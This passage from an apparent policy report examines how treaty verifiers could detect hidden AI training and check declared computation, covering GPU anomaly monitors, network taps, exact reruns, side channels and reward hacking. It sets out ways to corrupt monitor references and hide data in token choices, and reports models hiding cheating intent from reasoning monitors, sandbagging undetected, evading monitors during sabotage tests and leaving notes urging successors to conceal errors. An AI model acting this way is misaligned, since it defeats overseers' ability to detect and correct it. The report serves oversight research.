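The model learned only from declared work, which included no training workloads. It still flagged every window of training that ran alongside inference, and at least 99.9 per cent of windows for each of the other ways of disguising training. On a separate test day, it flagged 0.6 per cent of decode windows and 0.1 per cent of idle ones.

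The continuous monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so the median delay of 3.0 seconds is based on the other 141. Stricter and looser alarm rules also caught every episode.

For comparison, Kimpson trained a classifier on the same GPU, using examples of declared work, undisguised training and every disguise except the one being tested. It did nearly as well as the signature check. Its weakest result was on a run with varied timing, where it detected 76 per cent of windows. It also raised three alarms in the half hour of decode during which the signature check raised none, but half an hour is too short to show which method is better.

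An alarm from the signature check means only that the work differs from the declaration, whereas one from the classifier means that the work looks like training. The signature check therefore kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. Kimpson compares this kind of alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation.

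Kimpson tested only one small model on one GPU, and tested four of the five disguises only on development recordings, not on the separate test day. The recordings didn't include LoRA diluted with inference, the disguise that was hardest to detect in the earlier studies. The study also didn't test disguises tuned to the detector. An operator who tuned one might not have to change much, because the lowest-scoring window of hidden training beside inference scored 0.658, close to the threshold of 0.629. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641.

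### How recordings set the alarm threshold

The reference had two parts, recorded on different days. The isolation forest learned from the fitting set, which contained decode, prefill and idle. Kimpson then used the threshold set, which contained 170 windows of decode and 170 of idle, to decide how high a score should count as suspicious. The threshold is the score that 95 per cent of these windows do not exceed:

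$$\tau = Q_{0.95}\{s(x) : x \text{ in the threshold set}\}.$$

This leaves 17 of the 340 windows above the threshold, so the monitor should flag about 5 per cent of later permitted work if that work resembles the threshold set. The fitting and threshold sets need to be separate because a model tends to score the windows it was fitted to as less unusual than new ones. A threshold based on the fitting set would therefore be too low and cause extra false alarms.

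The check never uses examples of prohibited work, so what it flags depends entirely on these recordings. The few highest-scoring windows in the threshold set matter most. In Kimpson's set, nearly all of them came from idle, which scored higher than decode, so the monitor flagged far less than 5 per cent of decode on the test day.

### Loud and silent failures

To see what an incomplete reference would do, Kimpson deliberately left some of the declared work out of the recordings.

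| Work in the fitting set | Work in the threshold set | Training beside inference flagged | Result on declared decode and idle | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 100% | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode | Decode | 100% | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0% | No alarms | Silent |

Inspectors could make the mistake in the second row by accident if they recorded a GPU while it was working and forgot to record it while it was idle. The constant alarms would soon reveal the mistake.

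In the third row, the model has still learned only from decode, so it scores idle as very unusual. Adding idle to the threshold set therefore raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and all the training that ran beside inference. It also stopped flagging prefill, which hid the fact that prefill was missing from both sets. A verifier can prevent this particular failure by checking that every workload in the threshold set is also in the fitting set.

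An operator can also cause a silent failure on purpose by training during the recording. Kimpson found that corrupting either set could cause this failure, because training in the threshold set raises the threshold and training in the fitting set makes other training look normal. In some cases, corrupting a small share of the set was enough, so recordings may be unreliable even if they are mostly uncorrupted.

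Statisticians have found the same effect in other applications. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studied thresholds set this way on nine datasets. When outliers contaminated the reference data, the tests generally raised fewer false alarms but also detected fewer real outliers.

Suppose ten windows of prohibited work get into a threshold set with 340 permitted ones, and all ten score higher than the permitted windows. The threshold leaves 17 of the 350 windows above it, but only seven of those are permitted work. The monitor will then flag about 2 per cent of permitted work instead of 5. A verifier can't reliably detect corruption from a low rate, because Kimpson's sound monitor flagged only 0.6 per cent of decode.

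Less is known about this problem than about disguises. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that researchers working on monitors for industrial equipment have studied corrupted training data much less than attempts to evade a finished detector.

### Keeping prohibited work out of the recordings

The verifier's most direct safeguard is to control the recording. Kimpson concludes that the operator must be unable to train while the verifier records. The experiment shows why this control matters, but it did not test whether inspectors could achieve it, because Kimpson made all the recordings without an adversary present.

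Scher and Thiergart are unsure how much access inspectors would need to be confident that the code they see is the code that runs. Attestation could help, though it has the weaknesses described earlier. Inspectors would also see some of the operator's most valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limited communication with their home country. The operator could still keep its users' data private, because a model should draw power in much the same way whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity.

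Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead record the declared work on its own secured hardware, so that the operator couldn't train during the recording. But the hardware would have to be very similar to the operator's, and a hidden flaw in it could still corrupt the reference. Kimpson recorded and monitored the same GPU, so the study doesn't show whether a reference from one GPU would work on another.

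Baker and colleagues also warn that, even with clean recordings, an operator might find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping the work's usual signature, and use the saved chip-hours for something else. They recommend testing whether this is feasible and, if so, adding constraints or measurements to prevent it.

A verifier could try to clean existing recordings that it doesn't fully trust. The simplest way is to delete the most unusual windows, but Bashari and colleagues show that this can remove honest data too and cause too many false alarms. In Kimpson's threshold set, it would have removed mostly idle windows. Bashari and colleagues propose checking the most unusual items individually, with a budget of perhaps 50 checks, and deleting only those that prove to be contaminated. A verifier could check each suspicious window by asking the operator to account for it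 and then repeating the work.

This should help most against accidental contamination, because the statistical analysis assumes that contaminating items usually score higher than permitted ones and were not chosen to defeat the test. Training activity in the fitting set may score low because the model has learned to treat it as normal, so the verifier might not check the windows that contain it.

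### Testing the monitor with known training

Since a silent failure produces no warning, the verifier has to run a positive control, which tests the monitor with work it should flag. When Kimpson ran undisguised training, the working monitor flagged 100 per cent of the windows, while the monitor with the incomplete reference flagged 0.17 per cent. A single control run would therefore have exposed the failure.

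The same control did not detect a corrupted threshold set. Kimpson added just enough training to the set to make the monitor miss every window of one hidden run, the one that most resembled declared work. The monitor still flagged at least 99.66 per cent of undisguised training despite the raised threshold, because such training scores higher than that hidden run.

A control can also fail if it uses the wrong kind of training. When the fitting set contained some full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, the monitor missed all of another full fine-tuning run but still flagged all LoRA training. A verifier who used only LoRA as a control would have thought the monitor was working.

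Kimpson therefore recommends controls that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden work would. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow when the operator may have a disguise that the verifier hasn't thought of. Needing such controls also removes some of the signature check's advantage over a classifier. Although the check can run without examples of disguised training, the verifier still needs them to test whether it works.

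Adding control runs of one kind of training can't make up for having none of another. If a monitor flags all of 300 independent control windows from one kind of training, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the monitor misses less than 1 per cent of such windows, but has learned almost nothing about how well it detects other kinds.

The verifier should also supply the control program. Otherwise, an operator that had corrupted the reference could choose a conspicuous form of training to make sure that the control set off the alarm. Running a control on the operator's hardware would require an exception to the ban on training, perhaps limited to a very small model that the verifier deletes afterwards.

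### Drift, new workloads and updates

A clean reference can still become outdated. In Kimpson's study, decode changed little across five runs over five days. The monitor flagged only 5 of 850 windows, each the first of its run. Idle varied more, with 0.1 per cent flagged on the test day and 9 per cent on the next day, when Kimpson recorded the threshold set. As described earlier, short references taken from a single day raised far more false alarms on other days, so a verifier should record each kind of work in several sessions. Five days are too few to show how a firmware update or a change of season would affect the readings.

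Dividing the reference into shorter pieces might make it less sensitive to such changes. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared GPU programs with trusted recordings of the same programs. They argue that one long recording is fragile because scheduling, other programs and different inputs all change the signal. Their system instead checks each stage separately, using markers the program itself produces to show where a stage begins and ends. In controlled tests, it detected up to 100 per cent of attacks, with a false-alarm rate as low as zero.

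However, Almusaddar and colleagues were protecting a program's owner from a remote attacker, and assumed that nobody had tampered with the GPU's counters. A treaty verifier would be monitoring the owner, who could put a false marker on any stage, so the verifier would need to find the boundaries between stages from its own measurements.

Inspectors will have to work more often as new workloads are permitted, because the verifier needs reference recordings of each one. When Kimpson left prefill out of both parts of the reference, the monitor flagged all prefill. A single detector could accept decode, prefill and idle once it had been trained on all three, so the verifier doesn't need a separate detector for each workload. Scher and Thiergart expect most AI chips to run only a few types of inference, which would keep the list of workloads short. They don't know how finely to define a type,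 or whether an AI model would have the same signature on 16 GPUs as on 128.

An operator that often changed its models or serving software might need inspectors to return every few weeks. A longer list of permitted work could also give an operator more signals to imitate when hiding training. Kimpson did not test how the check's performance changes as the list grows.

An operator could manipulate a monitor that, for convenience, updates itself from recent readings it hasn't flagged. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) describes how an attacker can feed chosen data to a detector that keeps learning, until the detector accepts something it should have flagged. The operator would have many opportunities to do this because it chooses what its GPUs run every day.

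Updating the reference only from recordings made under the verifier's control, and keeping the old version for comparison, is safer. The verifier can also store recordings of known training, some of it disguised, and score them again after every update. Rescoring takes almost no computation and doesn't require the operator to run anything. If the scores fall, or the threshold rises towards them, the new reference has made the monitor less sensitive to those kinds of training.

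## Can declared computations be checked against network records and repeated runs?

The earlier checks mostly infer what a chip did from its power use, counters or timing. A verifier could instead collect evidence of the work itself. If an operator declares that an approved model answered a certain question, the verifier can run the same model on the same question and compare the answers. This only works if the operator can't rewrite its records before the comparison.

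*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes making tamper-evident records of data as it enters or leaves the datacentre. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, would cover every link between the AI chips and the outside world. The taps would hash the traffic, and the verifier would store the hashes. Each hash is a commitment, because the operator can't later find different data that produces the same hash. Months later, the verifier could pick any hash and demand the data behind it. Nobody has yet built the complete device, although stock exchanges and armed forces already use many of its components.

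### From the cable to the commitment

The process for a single question runs as follows.

1. A gateway inside the datacentre decrypts the user's question, as many datacentres already do, and sends it through the tap to the chips. The answer leaves by the same route.
2. The tap computes one hash for each group of data packets, without interpreting their contents.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier over a separate optical fibre, and the operator receives a copy.
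4. Both sides record when each hash arrives. MIRI advises against letting the tap add the time, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could carry a hidden message.
5. The operator keeps the full traffic and a list of the questions and answers behind each hash.

The operator has to store a lot of data. In the paper's example, 100,000 GPUs each generate 2,000 tokens a second, and every token leaves in its own 200-byte message. A year of this traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes, and the hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million. The paper estimates that this is less than 1 per cent of the datacentre's cost. Sending several tokens in each message would considerably reduce the amount of data.

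Grouping packets also protects the operator's secrets. If a hash covered a single token and nothing else unpredictable, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match. When each hash covers 100 packets, there are far too many combinations to try.

### Two sides that distrust each other's electronics

The operator needs to know that the tap sends the verifier only hashes, and the verifier needs to know that those hashes are correct. The design lets each side watch the other's equipment, which avoids having to build a processor that both sides trust, a difficulty for FlexHEG.

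It does this with passive optical splitters, in which fused strands of glass divide the light from one fibre between two. A splitter contains no electronics that could hide a malicious circuit, so both sides can inspect it. One splitter shows the operator everything that the verifier's hash processor sends. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match.

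The hash processor could still send a hidden message by varying the timing or shape of its light pulses. To prevent this, the operator's own device receives each hash and retransmits it on a regular schedule. A second splitter sends the verifier a copy of the retransmission, so the operator can't alter a hash unnoticed.

The operator might also hide messages in its outgoing traffic, because the sender can freely choose some of the numbers in each packet's header. A device called an active warden replaces these with random numbers and sends the packets at regular times. But whoever supplied the random numbers could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Each side first commits to a secret string of bits, then both reveal their strings and combine them, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If one side commits to 1011 and the other to 0110, the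 result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to choose before seeing the other's string.

### What happens when the verifier challenges a hash

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the operator sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the operator must supply both questions, both answers and their positions in the traffic. A checking computer rebuilds the packets, checks them against the hash and runs the model again.

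MIRI would keep the checking computers in an isolated room inside the operator's datacentre, so that no confidential data leaves the site. The room would hold at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster would repeat the check, and a result would leave the room only if they all agreed. The verifier would then learn which hashes passed, but wouldn't see the questions or answers.

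These clusters need fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust completely. In MIRI's design, a much simpler device gives the chip the inputs and compares the chip's output with the result the operator claimed. The device withholds the claimed result from the chip, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

Missing data, or data with the wrong hash, counts as a failure by the operator. A rerun with a different result is harder to interpret, because the cause might be a false declaration or a technical fault. MIRI leaves it to the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate.

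### How many jobs must the verifier repeat?

The verifier doesn't have to repeat everything. If a fraction $q$ of the recorded jobs is false, a randomly chosen job is sound with probability $1-q$. The chance of catching at least one false job among $n$ random checks is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

If 1 per cent of jobs are false and the verifier checks 300,

$$P = 1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

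This result hardly depends on how many jobs the operator ran, so checking a very large datacentre takes about as many reruns as checking a small one.

| Jobs checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

If a rerun exposes a false job only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 95 per cent to 78 per cent. Sampling also works badly against rare violations. If a single prohibited answer among a million would matter, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it.

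The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If an honest job fails its check 1 per cent of the time, 300 checks of an honest operator have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. The verifier therefore needs a very reliable test of whether two runs match.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

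A GPU splits long sums among many circuits, and how it splits them depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Different splits can give slightly different sums, which can change the token the model picks and therefore the text that every later token is based on. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose its highest-scoring token.

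The method sets a tolerance for these differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, the starting value for the random numbers, they should nearly always pick the same token. In the tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched.

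When the choices differ, the verifier measures how far apart they were. Let $\ell_i$ be the verifier's score for token $i$, $g_i$ the random number and $T$ the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness affects the choice. If the verifier would have picked token $v$ and the operator reported token $o$, the difference is

$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_o + T g_o).$$

A matching token gives a δ of 0. If the two totals are 5.20 and 5.17, δ is the difference, 0.03, which rounding might explain, but a δ of 3 would be suspicious. The verifier limits the effect of extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. It sets the threshold beforehand by running the declared model on trusted hardware, including every type of GPU that the rules allow.

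Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints, which are short summaries of the model's internal values that the operator records as the model generates each token. The table shows roughly how many tokens each method needed for nearly perfect detection, at false-alarm rates of up to 1 per cent, on two 8-billion-parameter models.

| Undeclared change | Tokens alone | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
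| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 100–500 | 1–4 |
| Stored intermediate values compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | A handful |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | Can't detect it |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Up to a few thousand | Can't detect it |

A third model, with 30 billion parameters, varied more between types of GPU. When the threshold allowed for this variation, the basic token method could no longer reliably detect the change in temperature, although it could when both sides used the same hardware and software.

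With the token method, the operator's only extra work is keeping the seed and the output. The verifier has to rerun the model, but it can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. In these tests, fingerprints took up from less than 1 byte to about 7 bytes per token.

A more basic weakness is that fingerprints can't prove the model wrote a text, only that it processed it. An operator could write the text by any means, then run the approved model over it and record valid fingerprints.

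Any tolerance also lets the operator choose among acceptable tokens and use those choices to send a hidden message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates, based on earlier tests, that these choices could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This rate assumes that the operator controls every answer and that the GPUs are always busy, but it gives the verifier a strong reason to want reruns that match exactly.

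### Can reruns match exactly?

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that declared computations can usually be checked by repeating them, because differences between runs come from missing information rather than chance. Cankaya ran several models with ordinary software on NVIDIA GPUs and got results identical to the last bit when the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to record one extra number, the batch size, for each pass through the model.

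He found one real source of randomness. Some programs for compressed models add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Switching to a different program removed the problem.

The verifier may not need the same GPU as the operator. Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models on an ordinary processor, and it predicted every bit of a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. If an operator lied about its hardware or software, the rounding errors would usually reveal the lie. But the program is a slow proof of concept. Cankaya also led the network-tap design and wrote MIRI's overview, so one researcher is behind much of the case for this approach.

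Others doubt that exact matching will suit real services. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that forcing GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order removes the parallelism that makes them fast. An earlier set of programs that fixed the order lost about 20 per cent of throughput, though the developer DeepSeek claims minimal losses for its own version. This objection applies less to Cankaya's method, which records the order instead of fixing it.

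Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because providers use custom software and many kinds of GPU. This argument is a good one when customers are comparing commercial services. A treaty could require operators to record their settings, but it would also have to cover every custom program they use.

The result for one request can depend on what the other requests in its batch contain, as well as on the batch's size. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found this effect in models that turn text into lists of numbers for search. With one 8-bit format, values changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs. Cankaya never saw this effect. Where it does occur, the verifier would need the whole batch to repeat a run exactly.

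Cankaya's results also suggest that reruns can miss hidden computation when prompts are long. An operator could hide computation by adding undeclared requests to a declared batch, but changing the batch size normally alters the rounding. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference, so an exact rerun of a declared request would match whether or not the operator had added hidden ones.

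### Evidence about training

A verifier can also check training by repeating parts of it. The operator commits to a training transcript, which contains the starting weights, the data and its order, the settings, and copies of the model saved at intervals, called checkpoints. The verifier picks a random segment between two consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training from the first, and checks whether it reaches the second. If a transcript has 10,000 equal segments, repeating 300 of them takes 3 per cent of the original computation.

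Proof-of-learning uses this kind of record to show that someone did the work of training a model. Its reliability depends on how closely the verifier can compare checkpoints. Rounding differences can build up over thousands of steps, so the verifier needs either exact replay or a tolerance. With a tolerance, an operator might construct false checkpoints that fall within it without doing all the training. Sampling can also easily miss a change made in one place. If the operator altered a single segment out of 10,000, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour, 300 checks would have a 3 per cent chance of including it.

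Network taps are harder to use for training than for serving a model. The chips serving a model can work in groups of a few hundred, with fairly little traffic in or out of each group. Training exchanges far more data between groups, so MIRI expects the taps either to surround the whole training cluster or to sample its very fast internal links.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that lets a verifier check that a computation was correct without seeing its secret inputs, so it could remove the need for a secure checking room. For example, an operator could prove that a model with a certain hash produced a certain output without revealing the weights. Most current systems do, however, reveal the model's architecture.

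Producing such proofs takes a lot of computation. MIRI cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, based on a separate pass for every token. MIRI counts one pass over the finished answer, which seems reasonable for a check after the fact.

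MIRI estimates that one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day. An operator with 200,000 GPUs could set aside 100 of them to produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If all of these passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests were false. MIRI assumes 17 billion requests a day, so almost 5 million could still be false. The figures leave out the 986 seconds that zkLLM spent preparing commitments, and nobody has tested the method on a frontier model.

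These proofs also use whole numbers, so they don't reproduce a GPU's rounding. MIRI considers imitating that rounding inside a proof an open problem. Until someone solves it, the values computed in a proof may differ slightly from those that left the datacentre.

Even a flawless proof may be of little use to the verifier, because it covers only the computation that the operator proved. That could be an approved model answering meaningless questions, or a long training run on worthless data. The verifier can reduce this problem by choosing which recorded traffic the operator must account for, but it still wouldn't know what else the chips did.

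### What the taps miss

The tap does not record work that sends nothing through it. The tap design is meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, and other methods are needed to detect the work itself. MIRI suggests adding up the time and memory the declared jobs needed and comparing the total with what the machines could have done. A power meter gives only a rough check on this, as the range of values for β showed.

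At 5,000 bits a second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, but a message of 1,000 characters would take less than two seconds. Limiting the hidden flow of data therefore protects well against model theft or training spread over several sites, but much less against an operator who wants a short answer to an important question. The tap design also does not limit messages hidden in incoming questions.

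The operator might bypass the taps with an undeclared cable or with a side channel, here meaning any physical effect that can carry data out of the machines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, published in May 2026, surveys these channels and proposes to limit them to a few thousand bits a second, since stopping them completely would be much harder. The limit on any channel is

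$$C = B\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of bits per second, $B$ the range of frequencies available, $S$ the strength of the signal and $N$ the strength of the noise. The verifier can make the signal weaker or the noise stronger. To limit a channel with a range of 1 gigahertz to 1,000 bits a second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

| Channel | Rates in the survey (bits per second) | Main proposed defences |
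|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | 300,000 at very close range, using ordinary memory chips | Metal enclosures, jamming, antennas |
| Power cables | 1,000 using software alone; millions with added hardware | Filters, added noise |
| Sound in air | 800,000 over 0.7 metres | Enclosures, microphones, inspection |
| Vibration in solids | 17 million through 6 centimetres of steel | Air gaps, vibration isolation |
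| Cooling water | Hundreds of thousands (estimate) | Breaking the water column in a tank, grounding |
| Extra signals in optical fibre | Millions (estimate) | Converting the light to electrical signals and back |

The verifier generates the jamming noise, so it can subtract that noise from its sensor readings and look for signals the operator might be hiding in it. The operator's receiver can't subtract the noise.

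Filters alone would not be enough for power cables. The survey calculates that typical high-security filters could still let through 10,000 bits a second per cable when signal and noise are equally strong. A group of eight racks has 64 such cables, so together they could let through 640,000 bits a second, far above the target. The survey therefore proposes adding noise to the cables as well.

The survey estimates that parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price, excluding guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy $40 million of equipment, and if a tenth of all racks had been altered, the search would have only a 65 per cent chance of finding one. These proposals come from three weeks of research and have no prototype. Even if they worked, the model's answers might still hide 40 million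 bits a second, thousands of times the survey's target, so more exact reruns seem more urgent.

None of these checks cover machines that the verifier doesn't know about. Exact reruns, like the timed puzzles described earlier, also may not reveal that an undeclared card stood in for a declared one of the same model, since Cankaya found that such cards give identical results.

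## Can signals read from a model be trusted when its developer can retrain it?

A verifier who knows exactly which model ran on which chips still has to assess the model itself, including whether it could help someone build a weapon. The usual evidence is the model's test scores. The verifier might also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before answering, or use probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's activations (the values it computes internally).

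The developer can change the model that all these signals come from. It can train the model on the quantity that the verifier measures, so that the reading improves more than the behaviour does. It can also submit one model for testing and deploy another, or run many tests and report only the favourable ones. All of this can happen even if the instruments work perfectly. Training can also make a signal unreliable when nobody intends to deceive.

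### Training against a monitor

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader often scores the model's attempts at a task. Sometimes the model learns to score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o, an older model, to monitor the reasoning of a frontier model during training. GPT-4o detected reward hacking in coding tasks much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers also tried lowering the frontier model's score whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to cheat without writing down its intention. A model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by leaving its intention out of its reasoning, and the monitor's readings look the same in both cases.

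Test scores have a similar weakness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that training on even limited extra data from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, could raise a model's performance on ArenaHard, a related test, by up to 112 per cent in relative terms. The paper concludes that developers were fitting their models to the site's peculiarities rather than improving them in general.

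Probes detect internal patterns that tend to accompany behaviour such as deception. Further training can change those patterns, so a verifier would have to recheck each probe after every round of training and keep the probe's readings out of the training reward. OpenAI already relies on classifiers of this kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that reads activations at every token the model generates and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computation it monitors.

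### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but it was less confident in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning.

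OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease on the company's standard tests. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

The decrease makes other good news about Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If $m$ is the share of tasks in which a model misbehaves and $d$ the share of those cases that the monitor detects, the share of tasks flagged is

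$$F = m \times d,$$

leaving aside false alarms. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 10 tasks and the monitor caught 8. Four flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved in 5 tasks and the monitor still caught 80 per cent of them. They could also mean that it misbehaved in 10 and the monitor caught only 40 per cent. OpenAI's monitors read actions as well as reasoning, so their detection rate may have fallen much less than that, but the number of flags can't settle the matter.

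Astra's design also changed, so it is not clean evidence that training pressure damages monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so may do more of their reasoning without writing it out. The experts Fortune interviewed worried more about other companies taking the technique further than about its effect on Astra.

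Models can also learn to hide problems without being told to. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training advising its future versions to conceal errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

### Can an outsider check what the graders saw?

One precaution is to hide the model's written reasoning from the graders, so that training doesn't reward reasoning for looking good. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI included this in guidelines it published in September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls fully developed safety cases an "aspirational north star".

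Developers have broken this rule by accident without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning of Anthropic's Mythos model to the reward process. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which, Opus 4.6, also had a separate, smaller exposure.

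OpenAI found similar mistakes when it built a system to scan its past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected graders scored 1.5 per cent of the model's attempts. OpenAI investigated, concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm, and shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that conclusion but shows how much an outside reviewer has to take on trust.

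OpenAI's two main pieces of evidence were that seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer worried about effects too small for these methods to measure. OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't, and found that they disagreed about as often as two graders with slightly different instructions. If that background disagreement is around 3 per cent, the comparison could miss an effect on 1 per cent of scores. The reviewer guessed that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the unnoticed pressure could equal that from

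$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

tokens of training directed entirely at the reasoning. That may be more than in almost any published experiment on how such training damages monitoring. OpenAI knows the true size of the run but keeps it secret for commercial reasons.

A rare but important statement could also disappear without changing the general score. In the reviewer's example, the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marks the model down only in those cases. That is about 15 attempts in a million over the whole run (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the training had suppressed evidence of this sort.

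OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, but the reviewer still judged that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected it to reassure people. A treaty verifier would have to make roughly that assumption.

With complete records, a verifier could check the graders fairly easily by inspecting exactly what each one received in a random sample of attempts. If 1.5 per cent of all attempts had exposed reasoning to a grader, a sample of 300 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Getting the records and knowing that they are genuine is harder. OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage for transcripts of what its AI agents do, which prevents later edits but still lets the developer decide what to store. If the developer sent the verifier hashes of the graders' inputs during training, the verifier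 could detect later changes to them. It could also repeat randomly chosen training steps to check whether those inputs produced the recorded scores and updates.

Two outside groups will soon see more of how OpenAI trains its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will study, among other things, whether training gives models a reason to undermine their safeguards and whether monitors could detect reasoning about doing so. UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Apollo will receive relevant code and data, along with the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and any available reasoning, and will be able to query intermediate versions of models. METR, which tests frontier models, will be able to sample model versions, training attempts and monitoring records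 from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

This is much closer than a published summary to what a check would need. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, feasibility or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

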